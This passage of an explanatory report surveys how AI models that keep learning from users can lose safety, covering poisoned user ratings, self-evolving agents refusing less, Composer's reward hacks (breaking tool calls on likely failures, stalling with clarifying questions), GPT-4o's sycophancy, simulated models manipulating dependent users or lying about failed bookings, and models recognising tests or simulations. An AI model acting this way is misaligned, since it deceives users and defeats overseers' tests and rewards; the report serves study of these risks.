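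However, a choice between two options reveals the effect more easily than an open question does. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model mostly answered as it had before this training. Even when half of a much larger dataset was malicious, the false claim about the animal appeared in only 16% of answers. Code was the exception, and 60% of the model's solutions contained a known security flaw. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit a model already has than to teach it a new claim. With a second training method, the model chose the false option in only about 11% of the two-option questions.

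The mechanism needs only one fine-tuning stage on a fixed set of ratings, so ordinary research covers it. The problem therefore remains even if learning during deployment is merely more fine-tuning. In deployment, an attacker could also see what the last update did and try again. Hillel and colleagues did not test this, or the defences that companies keep private, such as limits on how much one account can contribute.

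### Agents that learn from their own work

Related experiments measure safety while an agent improves itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that set their own exercises and trained on the results, without any users. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B this way for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. Safety drifted downwards throughout. One version was a pretrained base model, which started out refusing fewer requests than a finished chatbot would. But safety also fell in an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and an agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites it had previously avoided.

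Newer studies include users or many more steps, but they change the agent's notes and leave its weights alone. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored harmless experience from household tasks and work on websites. The success rate of attacks on them rose sharply at first and stayed high, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. *SEABench* (2026) adds pressure to satisfy users. Agents that had updated themselves completed more of the later tasks than agents that had not (47.2% versus 35.7%), but they also failed on safety in more of their attempts (32% versus 24%). The benchmark is a stress test, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

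Both results show that harmless work can make a model less safe even when its weights don't change. This is relevant to the dispute, although neither result counts as deployment-time learning. Shao and colleagues found the same effect in a far larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. After it collected strategies from three rounds of software tasks, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Fine-tuning research can't explain this part of the effect, because the model wasn't fine-tuned.

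### Training that nobody curated

Subramani and colleagues combine these worries in an argument about generalisation, meaning how training on some situations changes a model's behaviour in others. Developers curate a model's training before release, but an agent that learned well on the job might receive most of its training afterwards, on data nobody had selected. It would then be trained to do well at whatever work it was given, and would become more like the kind of agent that succeeds at that work.

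Some jobs reward bad habits. Subramani and colleagues point out that people in sales or negotiation often become better at manipulating others, and that people paid to attract attention may drift towards material that is gripping rather than true. They add that tasks lasting weeks could encourage a model to reason more about how to achieve distant outcomes. Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will learn from its training, as emergent misalignment has shown.

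The argument depends on two claims, and the evidence for them is unequal. The first is that ordinary jobs sometimes reward behaviour the developer would have trained out. Williams and colleagues showed this in simulation, and the goodbyes at Meta are a small real-world example. The second is that the behaviour spreads beyond the job that taught it. The best evidence for this also comes from Williams and colleagues, whose models carried harmful habits into new subjects within the same environment and often into other environments. When allowed to write out their reasoning, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never involved written reasoning. However, general tests of flattery and toxicity showed little change, so either the spread was limited or those tests missed it.

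Supporters of the continuity view can reply that curation does not depend on when the updates happen, since a company that fine-tuned on raw conversation logs once a year would have the same problem. Shao and colleagues partly disagree, because they regard limited control over the data as one of the main differences between self-evolving agents and ordinary fine-tuning, where developers can mix in safety examples. But a developer could also mix stored refusals into an hourly update. Hourly updates do not leave time for people to look at the data, so an automatic rule has to choose the examples.

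If that rule selects only for usefulness, safety can drift even when the two don't conflict. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that a selection process that leaves out relevant limits or counterexamples may keep updates that were safe only where the agent learned them. For instance, an agent might learn to skip a confirmation step in a test folder, where that is harmless, and then do damage by skipping it in a customer's accounts. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism, not a measured effect.

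### Filtering the conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tested a plain instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected answers as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every environment. In conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to notice.

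At Meta, Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such examples out of the model's training data helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Filters also reject good updates. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studies agents that store what they learn outside their weights. It reports that screening cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The check made before an update agreed with the results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Selection worked better for Kleine Buening and colleagues, who wanted conversations that contained useful feedback. Finding informative data seems easier than finding every example that teaches a bad habit.

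### Repeating the character training

Subramani and colleagues are more hopeful about character training, which teaches a model the traits and values its developer wants it to show. They imagine a developer giving a deployed learner a small amount of it every day before putting the new weights into use. They are cautiously optimistic but do not test the idea.

In the closest experiment, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data, but the model still encouraged harmful wishes almost as much as before. Its scores on safety tests improved, which made the problem harder to detect. One likely reason the harmful behavior persisted is that the examples did not resemble conversations with dependent users, so the model could be careful in one setting and harmful in the other. Alssum and colleagues had more success training a model to match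 its earlier outputs on stored prompts, but their harmful data did not depend on what the model did. Character training aims at broad traits and might carry over better than training on a collection of refusals. An experiment with Williams and colleagues' simulated users could test this.

A limit on drift from the original model has the same weakness if it is an average. Suppose a model gives harmful advice to susceptible users 1% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, and behaves as before with everyone else. With the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, the change for susceptible users is

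$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.22$$

If these users are 2% of the total, the average drift across all users is only 0.04, far less than the 0.30 in the earlier example of a model that had only learned to stop giving wrong answers. A developer would have to know which kinds of users to separate and measure drift for each. Han and colleagues penalised divergence from the original model in all their training, but the goodbyes still appeared.

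### Changing what counts as success

Reward design has the most direct evidence from real users. At Meta, lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 removed the repeated goodbyes and most of the loss in helpfulness, but also about two thirds of the gain in hearts. The incentive to say goodbye remained, since answers with "bye" were still nearly three times as common as in the original model. Han and colleagues suggest counting a heart only when the answer also scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would add no reward, but they left this for later work.

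Developers could also reward later reactions, because people may regret advice they liked at the time. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but it was too unstable to show whether this would help. They expect that better methods for long conversations would, if anything, make manipulation more effective. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single reaction with predictions of several user behaviours over different periods. A developer can then reward some behaviours and penalise others, which also makes a hack easier to diagnose. Someone must still recognise the hack first. Han and colleagues recognised theirs by reading conversations, which they note does not scale.

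## Systems that have learned from their users

Cursor, the maker of a code editor, has retrained two models on what programmers did with the models' output. Tab suggests code as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. Cursor has published a short post about each, giving its own performance figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

### Tab: suggestions that programmers accept or reject

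Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each suggestion based on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any that scored below 15%. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that they wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject.

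They used reinforcement learning. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. At 40%, a suggestion gains 0.15 on average. At 10%, it loses 0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. Changing the two rewards moves the threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

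Each update follows a standard formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ the state of the programmer's code, $a$ Tab's action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that Tab takes that action in that state, and $R$ the resulting reward. The average must be over actions chosen by the current version of the model. After one update, the logged suggestions come from an older version, so Cursor deploys the new version and collects reactions to it before updating again. When Jackson and colleagues described the system in 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrived.

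The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, 1,000 suggestions would have produced 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. The new model would have made 790 suggestions, with 303 acceptances and 487 rejections.

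This comparison can't show whether frequent updates helped, because Cursor compared a new model with an old one, not a two-hour schedule with a monthly one. Programmers also can't accept a suggestion that Tab doesn't show, so if the model stopped making some kind of suggestion and people later began to want it, the method would provide little evidence of the change. This problem resembles the echo chambers that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, and some randomness in what the model shows reduces it.

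### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, which it trains mainly in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Learning from real sessions avoids the errors that come from simulating the user.

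A cycle starts with software in the editor that records how people respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. The training program then adjusts all of the model's weights, not just a small added set as in LoRA. Cursor tests the new checkpoint on a suite that includes CursorBench, its own collection of programming tasks, and releases it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come entirely or almost entirely from the model being updated.

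Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits remained in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many cycles produced these gains.

The share of an agent's edits that last can rise without its code getting better. Suppose an agent attempts 80 easy edits, of which 95% last, and 20 risky ones, of which half last. Overall, 86% of its edits last. If it declines ten of the risky ones, the figure rises to 90%. Cursor's post doesn't show that this explains the gain, but Composer did learn something very similar at one point.

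### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. The model then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as bad outcomes. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the problem.

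The incentive has the same structure as the reward for Tab. If success earned 1, failure earned −1 and a discarded example counted as 0, a model would score higher on average by breaking the call whenever its chance of success was below 50%. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a neutral option so that it would stay silent when unsure, but gave Composer one by accident through the way it cleaned its data.

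In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The behaviour was harder to recognise as a fault because Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never pushed Composer back towards editing, so the rate of edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

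They argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain. They conclude that each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. That is reasonable when the user is a programmer whose code doesn't run, but the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of these cases it didn't.

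### Whether the hacks needed a live product

On the continuity view, Composer is clearly a case of fine-tuning. Each cycle is a bounded round of reinforcement learning on a chosen set of data, and Cursor tests the resulting checkpoint before release. Cursor also chooses the reward, though it doesn't choose how users react. When the reward went wrong, Cursor corrected it and trained again, as is usual in fine-tuning.

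Unwanted habits also appeared without live users. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that during training in simulated sessions, the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor's research team then added rewards for better behaviour. A simulation that discarded invalid tool calls would probably have produced the broken calls too, since that hack exploited a data-filtering rule and didn't depend on users' actions.

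The clarifying questions are better evidence for the novelty view. The advantage of asking them depended on having a user to answer and on how the live system turned the exchange into a reward. A simulation with realistic users might have revealed the same flaw, but Cursor finds users the hardest part to simulate. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated and behave differently as a result. Some faults may therefore appear only in the real product.

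Still, neither hack shows that a long sequence of updates causes problems that a short one doesn't. Cursor hasn't reported how many updates preceded either hack, whether training on the same conversations in one large batch would have had the same result, or whether Composer's behaviour drifted in ways its rewards and tests didn't measure.

The sequences of updates may also be fairly short. At one update every five hours, a version in service for 90 days would receive at most 432. About 1,400 MEMIT edits destroyed GPT-J, though editing a single fact is hardly comparable to an update from billions of tokens. New versions also interrupt the sequence. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, instead of continuing to train Composer 1.5, so the weight changes that Composer 1.5 had acquired from its users did not carry over. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi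 checkpoint and attributes its improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

Jackson and colleagues favour short cycles at Cursor because they think training on older data would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour after it has stopped being useful. This conflicts somewhat with the theory of performative prediction, in which less frequent deployment converges faster when users react strongly to the model. The theory rests on simplifying assumptions, so it doesn't refute their view. An experiment could address the disagreement directly by giving some users five-hourly updates and others weekly updates, from the same amount of data.

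### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User feedback can cause trouble much more slowly, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Another update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

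The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Two changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. For example, suppose the total reward gives weight $w$ to the main signal and $1-w$ to users' ratings. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.7 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

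| Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (before) | 0.760 | 0.660 |
| 0.45 (after either change alone) | 0.745 | 0.720 |
| 0.30 (after both changes) | 0.730 | 0.780 |

If either change were tested alone, the honest answer would still score higher, but with both changes, training favours flattery. These scores are invented, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

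The update generally did well in automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to trust the users' response. Two days after the full release, the company judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

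The GPT-4o update was an ordinary fine-tuning stage with a tested checkpoint, so it supports the continuity view's claim that the effects of training on user feedback do not depend on continuous updating. It also weakens Cursor's argument that users expose reward hacks, because user approval was part of both the training signal and the trial evidence that the training had worked. Programmers eventually find out whether their code runs, but someone who wants reassurance may never get an independent check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement about the episode, in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

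OpenAI's remedies would be difficult to fit into a five-hour cycle because, although automated tests can run every few hours, people need more time to notice that a model feels wrong. The company promised to test for sycophancy, let concerns about personality block a release, and give more weight to people's impressions of the model. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates.

Restoring the old version was straightforward because the change in behaviour followed a single release. If a model became slightly more flattering with each of several hundred updates, its developer would have to decide how far back to go. Restoring an early checkpoint would also discard any useful knowledge the model had gained since.

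### BlenderBot 3 and the quality of public feedback

Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, provides unusually detailed evidence about feedback from the public. Meta put it on a public website in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, call it an agent that "continually" learns, but they explain in a footnote to the title that they train it in successive large batches and do not update it online. By the terms of this dispute, it learned from deployment through stages of fine-tuning.

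The next version came from one such batch. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the conversations of adults in the United States who had agreed to share them. About 30% of the participants sent toxic messages or were trying to provoke the chatbot, according to an automatic classifier, so a public chatbot can collect bad training data even without a determined attacker.

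Users could rate each message and give a reason if they disliked it. Xu and colleagues tested how reliable these ratings were by asking three paid crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample.

| User's reaction to the chatbot's message | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
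| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs up revealed little about a message's quality, since most messages without one were good too. A complaint carried more information, but crowdworkers disagreed with around half of the complaints that a message was nonsensical or inappropriate. Some users may have been pressing the buttons for fun, and others may have had different standards from the crowdworkers. In either case, a program that treated every thumbs down as a sign of a bad answer would often penalize good ones.

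Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' judgements and users' ratings. They used it to label messages as good or bad, then trained the chatbot to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. Imitating people's messages would have been a poor substitute, because the crowdworkers judged only 66.3% of them good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's.

In the final comparison, evaluators judged 94.4% of the new model's responses good, up from 85.3% for the original. The new model also gave safer responses in difficult conversations. This is good evidence that one round of training on very messy public data can improve both a chatbot's responses and its safety, whereas fine-tuning on harmless tasks has made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. But paid workers supplied many of the labels, so users' reactions alone might not have been enough. A later round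 could also have gone differently, since people who enjoyed provoking the chatbot would have looked for new ways to do it.

### Recommendation and advertising models

Models that choose posts, videos or advertisements have a much longer history of learning in use. Such a model predicts whether a person will click on an item or keep watching, and the person's response provides a new training example almost immediately. Companies have updated some of these models continuously for many years, so this kind of learning is practical, at least for a model with a narrow task.

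Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* describes social media algorithms as a partial example of continual learning. The qualification is appropriate because a feed can also adapt to someone without any change in the model's weights, since the model takes their viewing history as input.

These systems have the feedback loop that concerns supporters of the novelty view. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, warns in the same article that fast, personalised feedback to a company's AI system could lead to dystopian outcomes. He would welcome continual learning if companies had better incentives, but as things stand he would rather they didn't offer it to the public.

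However, the effect of constant updates is hard to separate from the effect of the goal. A frozen model that maximised viewing time would also favour gripping material over accurate material. Continuous updates would let it find new gripping material sooner and respond as people's tastes shifted, but the harm wouldn't depend on them. Recommendation models also have no refusals to lose and no broad set of skills to forget, and if one deteriorates, its developer can often train a replacement on recent clicks. We can therefore learn more from their record about feedback loops than about what thousands of updates would do to a general language model.

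### What the largest developers do now

In January 2026, Transformer reported that developers still froze frontier models after deploying them. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from 2026, Dwarkesh Patel calls this a waste. He estimates that about 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that this work does little to improve the model. He argues that deployment reveals things no simulation can, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes a model makes there.

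The largest developers have since released products that persist for longer, but the published descriptions emphasise memory. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, introduced in September 2026, as agents that keep working after a session ends and retain context across projects. Meta's Muse remembers details about its user from earlier conversations, and Google's Gemini Spark also works around the clock. None of these features requires the underlying weights to change.

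Companies also continue to release named versions. In November 2026, ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and Meta a small model called Muse Ember. Models can be updated between numbered versions, as Composer shows, but none of these announcements describes a general model whose weights are continuously updated by learning from its users. Companies keep much of their training private, so the lack of such an announcement doesn't prove that nobody does this.

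SpaceX is the most plausible exception. It owns the developer of Grok, a general chatbot, and has also bought Cursor, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. The people who built Cursor's five-hour cycle now train models together with the people who build Grok. Cursor does not say in its announcement that Grok learns in this way, and it is uncertain whether it does.

There are commercial reasons for caution about models that keep learning. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a model with static weights because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept changing could behave differently for different users, which would also raise security problems. A company that has built its billing software around a model's answers may prefer an older model to one that improves unpredictably.

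Smaller suppliers are selling systems that let specialised models learn from their users. Datawizz (2026) offers a service in which a customer-support model learns from staff edits to its replies and treats a reopened ticket as a failure. The company tests each update on recent traffic before release and describes "continuous" as a setting customers can adjust, not something always on. The description comes from a press release and includes no results. The reward also has a loophole, since a customer who gives up won't reopen a ticket.

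### Predictions that 2026 would solve the problem

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, but he gave no date for solving it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By November 2026, there was no public sign that Douglas's prediction had come true for deployment-time learning in general models. Cursor had shown that a company could update a coding agent several times a day, but its system depended on large batches of feedback, a narrow field of work and repeated corrections to the reward. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and then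 absorb the new information without overwriting old memories. Engineers still do much of this work for Composer.

But Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and a broader definition would make his prediction look better. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that improved notes and retrieval will make a modest kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. Lambert likewise thinks larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from human learners. The persistent agents of autumn 2026 fit this expectation, although their feature lists don't show how well they learn.

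New designs could blur the distinction between weights and memory. Google's Titans pairs a large frozen model with a small memory module whose weights change whenever something surprising happens. Its successor, Nested Learning, has some layers that learn quickly and others that learn slowly. Google tested the idea in HOPE, a model with at most 1.3 billion weights, which outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real use. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far the work went towards solving continual learning, he said it might be enough but he doubted it.

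## Whether an evaluation still describes a model that keeps changing

A government safety institute's report on a frozen model stays accurate until the developer releases a new version. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that an evaluation of a model that learns in use has a half-life. A finding that the model gives no real help with biological weapons might be accurate at release, but every later conversation could make it slightly less accurate.

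CodeBot, the Initiative's hypothetical coding assistant, might drift by refusing less as users push back, or by learning how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously, so repeating the original test would not reveal the change. These scenarios are not based on measurements. Fine-tuning experiments have shown that harmless data can weaken refusals, but the Initiative does not estimate the half-life, which could be days or years.

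Model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, would go out of date too. Each card is accurate only for the checkpoint the developers examined. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the original training, what the model learned later, or both.

### Safety training that no longer comes last

Safety training and evaluation usually come last in a model's development, so no further training can undo their results before people use the model. Subramani, Arike and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, and they argue that learning during deployment eliminates it. Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed model behaves safely on every input, and that checking a model that changes its own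 weights has no clear end point.

Knoche is particularly concerned about changes in a model's concepts. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that it represents as harmful. If later learning changes which requests it represents that way, the model may comply with a request it would once have refused, even though nothing has directly weakened its tendency to refuse harmful ones. For example, a model that refuses to write malware might come to treat some requests for malware as routine security testing.

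Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, but this would also protect less if a model learned in use, because the model could acquire the material from its users. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and others that found filtering to be the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that filtering already offers less protection for openly available models, which anyone can fine-tune.

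That comparison supports the continuity view, because any further training means safety training no longer comes last. With learning during deployment, this would happen to the developer's own product by default, though the developer could still end every cycle with more safety training. Subramani and colleagues count faster repairs as a possible benefit, since a developer who saw a model misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could retrain it promptly instead of rewriting its standing instructions. They caution that a method that is good at teaching skills may be less good at correcting misbehavior.

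Subramani and colleagues also raise a concern that has less of a counterpart in fine-tuning research. A model may notice a conflict between two of its values, such as helpfulness and honesty, and decide that one matters more. A model that learns during deployment might keep that conclusion after the conversation ends, and if many copies shared its weights, all of them would inherit it. They present this mechanism as plausible but not observed, and say that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger it.

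### Testing every checkpoint, or releasing only snapshots

Supporters of the continuity view reply that a learner's weights at any moment form an ordinary checkpoint, which the developer can save and test. A company can test each checkpoint before people use it, as Cursor does, or keep the learner in-house and release only tested snapshots. An evaluation then remains valid for as long as its snapshot is in service.

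The Initiative objects that constant evaluation would become training data, so the model might learn to pass tests without becoming safer. This could happen if testers questioned the live model, but not if they tested a saved copy with learning switched off. A weaker version of the problem remains if the developer always discards checkpoints that fail and continues from those that pass, because this favours weights that do well on that particular test.

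Developers can now put a model through thousands of automated scenarios before release. For Subramani and colleagues, the main difficulty is that repeating this at regular intervals would take a lot of resources. The amount depends mostly on the number of models. A single shared model updated every five hours produces about five checkpoints a day, and giving each one 240 prompts means judging roughly 1,200 answers. In Stephanie Chan's scenario, where each of 500 companies has its own model updated every minute, the same test would mean judging 173 million answers a day from 720,000 checkpoints.

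Testers have to keep testing a model as it learns after release, and can't save money by doing all the work beforehand. Subramani and colleagues point out that an agent with months of experience is hard to simulate in advance, because invented experiences would lack the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use.

Snapshots avoid some of this expense, but users wait longer to benefit from what the model learns. If a full evaluation takes two weeks and the learner updates every five hours, the learner is 67 updates ahead by the time the snapshot is deployed. Users then react to the snapshot, so the data are less on-policy for the learner. A developer who wants fresh data therefore has a reason to shorten the tests.

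### What a small test can miss

Even a developer who tests every checkpoint can miss a steady decline. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the test consists of 240 prompts, the number Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used to measure attack success. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{240}} \approx 0.019$$

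or 1.9 percentage points. If the developer tests two checkpoints on separate samples of prompts, both results contain this error, and the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. By the usual statistical convention, the difference must be about twice as large as that, or 5.4 points, before the developer can rule out chance with reasonable confidence. A true rise of exactly 5.4 points would pass this threshold only half the time.

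If each update raises the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, a test of 240 prompts will show about one extra failure every four updates. A developer who compares each checkpoint with the one before it will see almost nothing but noise. Over 100 comparisons, the drifting model would set off an average of 2.7 alarms about a rising failure rate, compared with 2.5 false alarms for a model that never changed. Those 100 updates would double the failure rate from 10% to 20%, in about three weeks if the model is updated every five hours.

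As with the slowly rotating tasks in the linear model, the developer can avoid the mistake by comparing each checkpoint with the original one. The difference then includes all the accumulated drift, and it reaches 5.4 points after 54 updates. After 100 updates, a single test on 240 new prompts has about a 92% chance of detecting the drift.

The original checkpoint also never changes, so the developer can measure it once on a very large set of prompts. With 24,000 prompts, the sampling error in that measurement nearly disappears, and the smallest rise the developer can detect falls from 5.4 to 3.8 points.

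Reusing the same prompts helps in a different way, by removing the luck of drawing an easier or harder sample. Only prompts on which the two checkpoints differ then affect the comparison. If a share $b$ of the prompts newly fail and a share $c$ newly pass, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose an evaluation of 240 prompts is repeated after a model changes, and 3% of prompts switch results in each direction by chance. The standard error of the change in score is then 1.6 points, so a rise of 3.1 points, about two standard errors, is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

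The error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. For an assumed drift of 0.1 points per update, the table shows when a single test has an even chance of detecting the drift.

| Test of each new checkpoint | Compared with | Smallest rise that stands out | Updates before the drift is that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 new prompts | Previous checkpoint | 5.4 points | never |
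| 240 new prompts | Original, tested on 240 | 5.4 points | 54 |
| 240 new prompts | Original, tested on 24,000 | 3.8 points | 38 |
| The same 240 prompts, 3% switching each way | Original | 3.1 points | 31 |
| 2,400 new prompts | Original, tested on 2,400 | 1.7 points | 17 |
| 24,000 new prompts | Original, tested on 24,000 | 0.5 points | 5 |

Detecting a change of 0.1 points between neighbouring checkpoints would take about 690,000 new prompts per checkpoint. Fitting a straight line through all the results so far takes far fewer. With only 240 new prompts per checkpoint, a developer would have an even chance of detecting this drift after about 27 updates and 6,500 prompts in total. This works because the drift in the example is steady. A sudden drop in safety after the latest update would barely affect the line.

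Comparing each checkpoint with the original model and reusing the same prompts can also introduce errors. If a developer tests a model against the same original after each of 100 updates and uses the 5.4-point threshold every time, there is roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. An unusually good result for the original makes all later checkpoints look worse, which is another reason to measure the original on a large set. Reused prompts can leak into the training data, and a model could improve on those prompts alone. Reusing prompts also helps less as the model moves away from the original, because the two will disagree on more prompts.

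Rare failures are hard to detect whichever checkpoint the developer compares against. If a model passes all 240 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12,000 failures per million such requests. A test also has to cover the right behavior. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and more prompts on other subjects would not have measured it.

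The continuity reply therefore mostly works for a single shared model and a known risk. An evaluation of such a model expires, but the developer can estimate when. Suppose a test of 240 prompts gives a rate of 10%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the true rate drifts by 0.1 points per update, the drift exceeds that margin after about 38 updates, or eight days at one update every five hours. The reply is much weaker for thousands of personal models or for a risk that nobody has thought to test.

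### Watching the mechanisms inside the model

The Initiative hopes that developers will eventually be able to check a model's internal mechanisms as well as its answers. If researchers had identified 50 features that together produce refusals, they could check them after every batch of updates without sampling thousands of prompts. They might also notice a mechanism weakening while the model still passed its tests.

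The Initiative calls this a research gap, and the existing evidence suggests it is a large one. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama refused more than ever after training on stored refusals, but its refusals no longer depended much on the internal direction that had previously produced them, so an automatic check of that direction would have raised a false alarm. The Initiative also proposes separating the parts of a model that encode safe behaviour from the parts that learn. This would require a different design, because both currently depend on the same weights.

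Detailed logs of what a model learned would be easier to provide. They would help investigators find the updates that caused drift, though they wouldn't prevent it. Knoche likewise expects that if this kind of learning becomes standard, safety work will shift from testing before release towards monitoring models in use and analysing incidents.

### The European Union's AI Act

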